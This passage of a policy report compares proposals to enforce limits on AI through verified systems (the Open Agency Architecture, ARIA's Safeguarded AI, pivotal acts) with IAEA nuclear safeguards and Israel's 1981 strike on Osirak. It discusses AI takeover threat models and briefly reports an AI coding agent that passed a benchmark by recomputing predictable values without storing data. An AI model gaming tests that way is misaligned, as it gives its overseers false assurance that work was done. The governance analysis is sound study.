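# IAEA safeguards and strikes on nuclear programmes as precedents for enforcing limits on AI

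## What verified AI is meant to do, and why nuclear history is relevant

Verified AI is AI whose behaviour has been proved to meet a formal specification, relative to a stated model of the world. Some AI safety researchers want to use it to temporarily prevent anyone from deploying AI that could cause a global catastrophe. This would restrict states and companies, some of which would surely object. Governments have faced a comparable problem with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. They have mostly relied on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states accept by treaty, but occasionally one state has bombed or sabotaged another's nuclear programme. An AI scheme could follow either precedent, depending more on who agrees to which limits than on the mathematics.

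The scheme responds to what its proponents call the acute risk period, when some actor could cause an irreversible catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, listed ways this could happen in *AI Neorealism* (2022). People might use AI to destroy the world or take it over. An AI system might do the same on its own, acquire nearly all the means of production through transactions that each look innocent, or persuade people to adopt its goals. He also listed a security dilemma, in which militaries equipped with AI find that attack beats defence and strike first. A badly designed scheme for policing everyone's AI could plausibly cause that last outcome.

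Stabilization means using verified AI to prevent anyone, for a limited period, from deploying catastrophic AI. It is meant to allow more time for the harder problem of building an AI that shares human values.

### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's plan for doing this is the Open Agency Architecture. Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he asked how to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. His draft is dense, but Kolly and Segerie wrote a plainer account, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which he proofread. The plan can be summarised in five steps.

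1. People and AI assistants build a formal world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant parts of the world behave, from quantum chemistry upwards. Nobody can put exact probabilities on everything, so the model is really a large set of candidate models, and planners judge a plan by how it does in the worst of them. Human experts review the whole thing.

2. Stakeholders state what they want, and AI systems help them put it into the formal language of the world model. Most of these safety specifications are prohibitions. Dalrymple's analogy is that you can protect your hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A few specifications describe the job itself, including whatever course of action will end the acute risk period.

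3. A training process searches for a policy, which is a rule that turns what the AI has observed into what it does next. The search runs inside the world model, where a simulator hunts for ways each candidate policy could go wrong. A bargaining procedure then chooses among policies that suit different stakeholders.

4. A powerful AI, which nobody has to trust, looks for a proof that the policy meets the specifications. A small program checks the proof. Because engineers can verify the checker itself, a clever but dishonest proof-finder gains nothing by cheating.

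5. The stakeholders decide by some collective procedure whether to deploy. If they do, a top-level policy hands out tasks to narrower AI agents, and all of them run on timers.

How long the timers should run is unsettled. In the original draft, davidad suggested that the founding coalition might allow the top-level policy "some number of decades". Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example, with a minute for the narrower agents, and warn that relying on partial specifications for decades could be risky. A government deciding whether to accept the scheme would care a great deal whether it could revisit the mandate every week or the mandate would outlast several of its successors. It would also notice davidad's footnote about an initial phase in which the agent builds "planetary-scale infrastructure".

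The plan depends on four conjectures, which davidad states openly. Humans must be able to understand a world model accurate enough for the job. A manageable list of prohibitions must be enough to make catastrophe unlikely. Proofs on this scale must become feasible soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to switch to the method. Time limits must stop the system from locking in its effects. He thinks all four are plausible, and argues that if any one is false, that would show up before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

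Dalrymple guessed that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer commenting under Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible and doubted that the approach could certify even a robot factory. Kolly and Segerie noted that the best methods for verifying neural networks could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checks on trained agents still worked only in simple environments.

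### What a proof establishes

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues define the guarantee in terms of three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the model. In the strong form that stabilization would need, the claim looks roughly like this:

*For every model m in the set M, P_m(policy π violates specification φ) ≤ ε.*

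Here ε is the risk the stakeholders have agreed to tolerate. The guarantee is a bound on a probability. Dalrymple concedes in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe.

Within those limits, a proof is much stronger than a test because it covers every case the model allows, while testers try only a finite number. But a proof cannot show that reality is one of those cases, or that φ matches what people meant.

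*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both failures. An AI coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It delivered a sixfold improvement and passed every correctness test, but it did so by recomputing the benchmark's predictable values each time instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the database must store the data users give it, which is a gap between the requirements and the intent. The test data were also far more regular than real data, which is a gap between the model and the world. A machine-checked proof would not have closed either gap, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either one is closed.

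They are writing about ordinary software, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly to a model of the whole planet and a formal definition of catastrophe. It also weakens davidad's assurance that failures would show up before deployment, because a check against the model and the specification will not catch a prohibition missing from the specification or a mechanism absent from every candidate model. He can reply, correctly, that a wide set of models and very cautious specifications leave less room for surprises, but widening the set also makes it harder to find any useful policy that passes.

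The evidence on writing specifications is not encouraging either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, reports that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually grammatically correct but often wrong in meaning. The second step of the architecture depends on those translations being correct.

The inequality also has no term for consent. Suppose π shuts down an unlicensed data centre in a foreign country, and φ forbids injuring anyone. The same proof holds whether that country had signed a treaty allowing the shutdown or learned of it only when it happened. The people drafting φ could add a rule against acting without the local government's permission, and the proof would then cover that as well. But someone has to decide whether to include the rule, and no proof can show that they had the authority to decide. Dalrymple,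 Skalse and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk, but the verifier cannot check whether the people writing the specification followed that recommendation.

### From the architecture to ARIA's programme

Dalrymple's draft became Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. The original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets an autonomous agent act only within agreed and verified limits. The funded goal was a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. The thesis described defending humanity against rogue AIs as an eventual application. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade rival developers and states to take the slower,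 verified route together.

Both the technical plan and the political hope have since changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would more likely than not have picked nobody, because he now expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme instead expanded its verification toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. His leading candidate for a test case was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the open internet.

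In 2026 the programme moved further in that direction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that the original plan had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had proved this assumption wrong. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme has £59m in total and is due to end in late 2027. Eight projects are sharing £22m to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

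There is good reason to expect something useful from this. Ammann points to an earlier American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. But stabilization means restricting others, and a verified firewall or a hardened national grid protects its owner without doing that. No system able to stabilize the world exists, and ARIA's present plans do not include one. In a later comment on Kolly and Segerie's post, one of the two still called the architecture the only plan that could use a powerful AI to end the acute risk period somewhat democratically, but added that it would probably not happen in time.

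### Acts, processes and two nuclear precedents

AI safety researchers were already arguing about how the acute risk period might end and who would end it. A pivotal act is a single action that ends it, usually imagined as one AI developer forcibly stopping all the others. The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, who wrote of using an AI to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI systems. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected that a laboratory planning such an act would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposed aiming instead for a pivotal process, in which many actors bring about the same result together. He imagined states and companies separately building parts of an "AI immune system", including a much more secure internet and devices that physically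 disable computers running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking what violence Critch envisaged against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. The question is fair, and involving more participants does not answer it, because twenty governments can still coerce a twenty-first. Dalrymple calls his scheme a pivotal process and says its objectives need international agreement, but we can infer little from the number of participants about the position of those who stay out.

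Nuclear history provides an example of limits that states agreed to. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that they comply. The agency's safeguards use accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report what they find but cannot close a plant or arrest anyone, so governments decide how to respond.

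Nuclear history also includes unilateral counterproliferation, which means stopping another state's weapons programme by force or sabotage, without its agreement or a mandate from the UN Security Council. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, although Iraq belonged to the NPT and the reactor was subject to IAEA safeguards. The attack was preventive, meaning that it was aimed at a threat that might mature later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent threat.

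In this report, the enforcer is whoever applies limits on AI, and the constrained parties are the states and firms whose AI work those limits restrict. Verified AI could in principle help the enforcer with or without the constrained parties' consent. It could read monitoring equipment in data centres whose owners had agreed to it, and report breaches to a body those owners recognised. It could also break into data centres without their owners' agreement, and do so with a valid proof that nobody would get hurt. Would the enforcer inspect the constrained parties under rules they had accepted, or stop them because someone else had decided to?

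## How IAEA safeguards work and what states agreed to

The NPT divides states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Any other country could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. The main terms in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, are these:

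- Renunciation (Articles I and II). The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help states without them to make them. The others promise not to make them, receive them or seek help in making them.
- Safeguards (Article III). Each state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. No party may supply such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment designed for processing it, unless safeguards cover the material.
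- Peaceful use (Articles IV and V). Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology promise to share it. Article V even offers the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours.
- Disarmament (Article VI). All parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline.
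- Withdrawal (Article X). A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain itself to the other parties and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval.

The treaty was initially set to last 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they made it permanent. Supporters of stabilization also describe their restrictions as temporary. In the nuclear case, the restricted states, which far outnumbered the five nuclear-weapon states, took part in the decision to make the restrictions permanent.

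### From declaration to referral

Article III leaves the details of inspection to a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which each state without nuclear weapons signs with the IAEA. These agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

The process begins soon after the agreement takes effect, when the state sends the agency a report declaring all the uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds, apart from material still in mines and ore mills. The state also describes the design of each plant so that the agency can plan its checks.

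Next, the state accounts for its nuclear material. It divides its plants into zones called material balance areas, and operators measure what enters each zone, what leaves it and what it holds. The state reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days, and reports again within 30 days of every stocktaking.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. If an inspector has weighed a container and sealed it, and the seal is intact three months later, the earlier figure still holds. In much the same way, inspectors can rely on earlier measurements of material in a storeroom if camera footage shows that nobody has moved it.

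Inspectors then visit the plant to compare its records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes them tipping cans of nuclear material to test the weight, and choosing items at random so that a state cannot know which ones are safe to tamper with. A state can object to individual inspectors, but the agency's Board of Governors may step in if the state keeps objecting. If the agency thinks it has too little information, it can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the usual places.

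Analysts at IAEA headquarters evaluate each state as a whole about once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists the three kinds of information they compare: the state's own reports, the inspectors' findings, and everything else, such as news stories, scientific papers and tips from other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration has to be consistent with all three.

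If inspectors find a problem, they tell the Director General, who passes their report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Under the template, the Board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, even without showing that anyone is building a bomb. It must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute over this finding by the Board.

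The last step is for the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, which the IAEA's Statute requires but sets no deadline for. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 because, according to Al-Monitor (2026), Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board did not refer the matter to the Security Council until September 2026. The Express Tribune (2026) reported 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions.

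### What the agency can and cannot do

Apart from inspecting, asking questions and reporting, the agency can impose only light penalties. Under the Statute, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members supplied, and the agency can suspend a state's membership rights. These penalties would not deter a government determined to have a bomb. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members has a veto, and they are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

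States also limited how much inspectors could learn. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and must avoid hampering a country's economic development. A state can have inspectors study especially sensitive designs on its own premises and leave without a copy. These terms presumably made inspection easier for governments and their nuclear industries to accept.

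Safeguards also have a gap for military uses other than bombs. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, for example, if it tells the agency, promises not to use the material for weapons and puts it back under safeguards afterwards. The agency has no right to see the classified details.

### Significant quantities and missing plutonium

The template defines the objective as "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. How quickly diversion must be detected depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The quantities and conversion times in the table below come from the IAEA's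 safeguards glossary. The last column uses Baker's typical intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
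| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

For the most dangerous materials, the interval between inspections is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in principle finish its bomb parts between two visits. Critics also think the quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council that a state with moderate skill could get a 20-kiloton explosion from 3.5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. If that is right, the agency's 8 kg is enough for two bombs.

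The main accounting test looks for material unaccounted for, or MUF:

*MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE*

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that operators find at the end. At a power reactor the fuel comes in separate, countable assemblies, so MUF should be zero. Material is much harder to account for at plants that handle powders and liquids, because every measurement is slightly off.

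Suppose a plant separates plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 200 kg, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg, so it should have 300 kg left. The operators find 290 kg. The 10 kg difference is more than a significant quantity, but it may just be measurement error. The IAEA's glossary gives the expected measurement uncertainty for such plants as 1%, which for 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

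That 80 kg is a standard deviation, so plants where nothing has been stolen will often show discrepancies of this size. If errors follow a bell curve and the agency accepts a false alarm one year in twenty, it should raise the alarm when MUF exceeds about 132 kg. A state that stole 8 kg over the year would then set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a state that stole nothing. Baker gives the agency's standard for the most sensitive materials as a 90% chance of detection. In this example, accounting alone would meet that standard only if the theft reached about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

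Better measurement only partly solves this problem. The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s. If instruments were ten times more accurate, the same test would still catch the theft of 8 kg only about a quarter of the time. Monthly stocktaking would cut the standard deviation to about 7 kg per month, making a single large theft much easier to detect, but the loss would still have to be roughly 20 kg in one month for the agency to have a 90% chance of detecting it. A thief could instead take a little every month, and a badly calibrated tank would repeat the same error at each stocktaking. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the accounting problem in a 1990 paper that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center has called seminal.

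At a large plutonium plant, the IAEA therefore relies less on showing that all the plutonium is present than on showing that nobody could have removed it unobserved. During construction, inspectors check the building against its plans, looking for pipes and rooms that should not be there. They use cameras and radiation detectors to monitor the places where plutonium could leave, seal what is in storage, and protect their own equipment from tampering. This approach is reasonable, but it requires the operator to tolerate a great deal of foreign equipment inside a working plant.

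### Iraq's undeclared sites

These checks don't help if a state keeps material out of its accounts. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited the facilities it declared. But it was also secretly trying to make bomb material at undeclared sites, and this effort grew after Israel bombed Osirak. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and they discovered how far the effort had gone. Baker writes that Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons despite inspections.

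The IAEA had the legal right to apply safeguards to all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not. In practice it mainly checked that declared material stayed where it should be, and it had few ways of learning about anything undeclared. It could have asked for a special inspection, but that would have meant openly suggesting that a member state was hiding something, and it would have needed a reason to pick one site over another. Iraq could therefore pass every inspection at its declared sites while running a weapons programme elsewhere.

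Some of the repairs needed no new treaty. In 1992 the Board began asking states to supply design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the agency began a wider reform programme, and its lawyers separated the proposals that existing agreements allowed from those that would require states to grant it new powers. The second group became the model for the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997.

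A state with an Additional Protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines and some buildings that contain no nuclear material but stand next to those that do. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places without resorting to a special inspection. Baker writes that they can go to nearly any location in the country, where they may wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of uranium or plutonium. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999.

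The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Even after a failure as serious as the one in Iraq, the agency could not give itself these powers and had to ask each government for them.

### North Korea's refusal and withdrawal

In North Korea, inspectors found a discrepancy and the state then withdrew its consent to inspections. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its safeguards agreement take effect until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once, so it might have had more plutonium than it admitted.

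In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

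That deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period. Lawyers still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

This was a different kind of failure from Iraq. The agency noticed the discrepancy within months of its first inspections, using little more than chemistry, and reported it as the rules required. Governments then had about a decade to respond but did not do enough. The rules also made it easy to leave. Under the template, a safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a state can use its right to peaceful nuclear energy to build most of what it needs for a bomb and then withdraw. Three months' warning is valuable only if other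 governments can act effectively in that time, or if the state's breakout time is much longer.

IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009. The agency's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return "if and when requested" as one of its aims. A state can also refuse access without leaving the NPT. Iran is still a party to the treaty, but it told the agency in February 2026 that attacks on its territory had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to an IAEA (2026) report.

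### How good the record is

The IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force during 2024, 137 of which also had Additional Protocols. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of these 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), again gives 75 broader conclusions for 2025, with 63 evaluations still under way.

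The agency gives its strongest assurance, the broader conclusion, for about two in five of the states with comprehensive agreements. Many of the others have almost no nuclear material, which makes the low share less alarming. The lack of a broader conclusion also does not necessarily suggest cheating. Ukraine went without one again for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from material the country had declared, and the agency found nothing there to suggest proliferation. However, the agency could draw no conclusion at all in 2025 about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

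The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six known cases of non-compliance in the history of safeguards, in Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The inspectors' own measurements first exposed just one of these, North Korea's. Romania's new government reported what the old dictatorship had done, and Libya confessed when it gave up its programme. Iraq's violations came to light after it lost a war. An exile group publicised Iran's hidden enrichment plant, and Israel had already bombed Syria's reactor by the time inspectors went to look. Inspectors did good work in several of these countries once they knew where to go, but the traditional system was poor at identifying those places.

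Baker finds that inspections under comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, whereas agreements with the newer Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the Protocol than it looks. A government planning a secret bomb would probably not volunteer for the Protocol, so the states under the strictest inspection are mostly those least likely to cheat. A violation that the system missed completely would also not appear among the known failures.

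The most important benefit of safeguards may be that some states never started a weapons programme because they expected to get caught. The IAEA's glossary describes this deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable", which seems right. But verification is cheap, with a worldwide budget of about $150 million in 2022, according to Baker.

### Was the bargain fair, and did states really consent?

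Critics of the NPT say that the bargain is unequal and that many states accepted it under pressure. The text is plainly unequal, since it lets five states keep their weapons because they tested them early enough, lets any one of the five block an amendment, and doesn't require them to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, partly to calm fears that safeguards would put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, according to the IAEA's glossary. More than fifty years after they promised to negotiate towards disarmament, all five still have nuclear weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, has long called it discriminatory.

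States also came under pressure to accept safeguards. The rule on exports makes it hard for a country without them to buy reactors or fuel, whether or not it supports the treaty. Some governments faced more direct pressure. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, to ratify the NPT and drop a planned purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium.

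Defenders of the treaty usually reply that nearly every state joined and stayed. An older fact sheet on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968) lists 188 parties, excluding North Korea. The parties extended the treaty in 1995 without a vote, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons might resent American missiles, but it also had a selfish reason to join, because the treaty bound its neighbours and let inspectors visit its rivals.

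Membership alone doesn't settle the matter, because leaving would have serious consequences and would look like an admission of guilt. The Additional Protocol is better evidence, because states can refuse it and remain in the treaty. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Brazil and Egypt were among them. Other governments had urged them to accept it for more than 25 years. They kept refusing, while keeping their reactors, remaining under inspection and staying in the NPT.

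## The 1981 strike on Osirak and its effect on Iraq's programme

As a member of the NPT from the start, Iraq had accepted inspection, and the IAEA had found no violation there by the time Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Politicians have often cited the strike as proof that a small, accurate attack can stop a weapons programme. Many of the historians who have since read captured Iraqi records and interviewed Iraqi scientists now doubt this claim.

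### From purchase to attack

According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq began considering nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared that Israel had them. It later asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor instead. Scientists use this type to expose materials to neutrons, and it is much less efficient at making plutonium. The reactor, which the French called Osirak, was built at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, next to a much smaller one.

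Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, lists the deal's conditions in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Iraq agreed to IAEA inspections, automatic cameras and French management of the reactor until 1989, and France promised to withhold fuel if Iraq misused it. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, undermined these assurances in September 1975 by publicly calling the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

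Israel first tried to persuade France to cancel the sale, then leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor core while it awaited shipment in a French warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and three scientists working on the project were murdered. Reiter attributes the warehouse explosions to Israeli agents, but says only that they may have been behind the murders. France delivered the reactor anyway, and the first fuel arrived in the summer of 1980.

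In July 1980 the American ambassador to Israel, Sam Lewis, warned Washington that Israel might attack. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a history by the US National Security Archive, describes his telegrams. The Carter administration told Israel that it was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their nuclear cooperation with Iraq. The warnings apparently never reached the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981 and was surprised by the strike that June.

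Iran attacked Osirak before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, two Iranian Phantom jets bombed the site but did only light damage, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying that the building was unsafe. The inspectors returned in January 1981, working at night under a blackout, and found all the fuel.

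Israel's security cabinet debated an attack on 14 October 1980. Time's *Attack* reports that the ministers' discussions were prompted partly by an intelligence estimate that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would work, and they feared the political consequences. Prime Minister Menachem Begin overruled them. On 7 June 1981 eight American-made F-16s dropped their bombs on Osirak in under two minutes and flew home without loss. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

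### Israel's case, premise by premise

The British government's files contain Israel's official statement, which the NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarises. Together with what Begin and his ministers said elsewhere, it amounts to four premises:

1. Iraq intended to make nuclear bombs and use them against Israel.
2. Osirak could supply the material.
3. Neither inspection nor diplomacy would prevent this.
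4. Israel had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive contamination.

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons. Ramberg cites records of private meetings between 1978 and 1981 in which he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed them to confront Israel. But he had not organised a programme capable of building them, and he had put two of his senior nuclear scientists in prison. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) quotes a study by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, based partly on interviews with Iraqi scientists, that describes the effort before the strike as "both directionless and disorganized". In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), she argues that Iraq bought Osirak to acquire know-how it would need if it later obtained a reactor that was better at making plutonium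 and not subject to inspection. Israel could reasonably worry about that too, although it was a more distant danger than the one Begin described.

Whether Osirak could supply a bomb depended on how Iraq used it. Iraq could take the fuel itself, which France had enriched to 93% uranium-235, but it had only about 12.5 kg. That fuel contained some 11.6 kg of uranium-235, less than half of what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Iraq could also put natural or depleted uranium in or around the core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. Estimates of the yield differ enormously. The table combines those that Reiter collected with figures from the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) and from an article by Hans Gruemm, then head of safeguards at the IAEA. The last column shows how long it would take at each rate to produce 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity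 for that material.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in spare core positions only | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq's own estimate, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a uranium blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |
| IAEA, best possible arrangement | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months |

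Israel's estimate of Osirak's plutonium output was not absurd, since the IAEA's own calculation is at least as high. Much of the disagreement is about whether Iraq could have surrounded the reactor's core with a blanket of uranium. The blanket would have turned Osirak from a poor source of plutonium into one that could produce enough for a bomb each year, provided that nobody noticed and France kept delivering fuel.

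The argument therefore rests mainly on inspection. *Safeguards and Tamuz* (Gruemm, 1981), the IAEA's fullest defence of its work in Iraq, describes agency plans that look demanding.

Once Iraq held more than a significant quantity of fresh fuel, inspectors would have visited every two weeks, and after the reactor started up, tamper-proof cameras would have recorded between visits. Inspectors could have looked down through the water at the core and easily seen a blanket. French technicians would also have been there every day. Reiter adds that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, which France, as the supplier, would have noticed.

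Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, objected in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, that they had to give notice, and that their authority was limited. Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors after the Iranian raid gave his criticism some force. But Richter had never inspected Iraq, and some French technicians stayed at the site with access to the fuel while the inspectors were away. The CIA also strongly believed that Iraq would have had difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

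Israel's better argument was that Iraq might stop cooperating. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman said that safeguards were good as long as a country respected them, but that it could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Iraq would then have lost its supply of French fuel and could not have run the reactor for long, but it would still have had the fuel already in the country. Ne'eman was right to worry about that fuel, because Iraq tried to make a weapon from its safeguarded French uranium before the 1991 Gulf War, although it failed.

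The claim about timing is weaker. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, rejected the idea that bombing a working Osirak would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Even if he was wrong, the danger of fallout would be a reason for Israel to strike before the reactor started up, but not evidence that Iraq was close to a bomb. The CIA judged that Iraq's nuclear programme was still rudimentary a few months before the attack. France had also just elected François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, although his foreign minister said in late May that France would honour its existing contracts.

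Israel was right about Saddam's ambitions, and its estimate of the reactor's capacity was defensible, but it was probably wrong that Iraq could exploit that capacity unnoticed. Israel may not have known everything France had done to prevent this. French officials had told the United States about secret technical measures, such as irradiating the fuel in advance, which makes it dangerous to handle, but it is unclear whether they told Israel.

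### Preventive attack and the law

Many lawyers accept some pre-emptive attacks as self-defence, for example when enemy bombers are already on the runway. Far fewer accept preventive ones.

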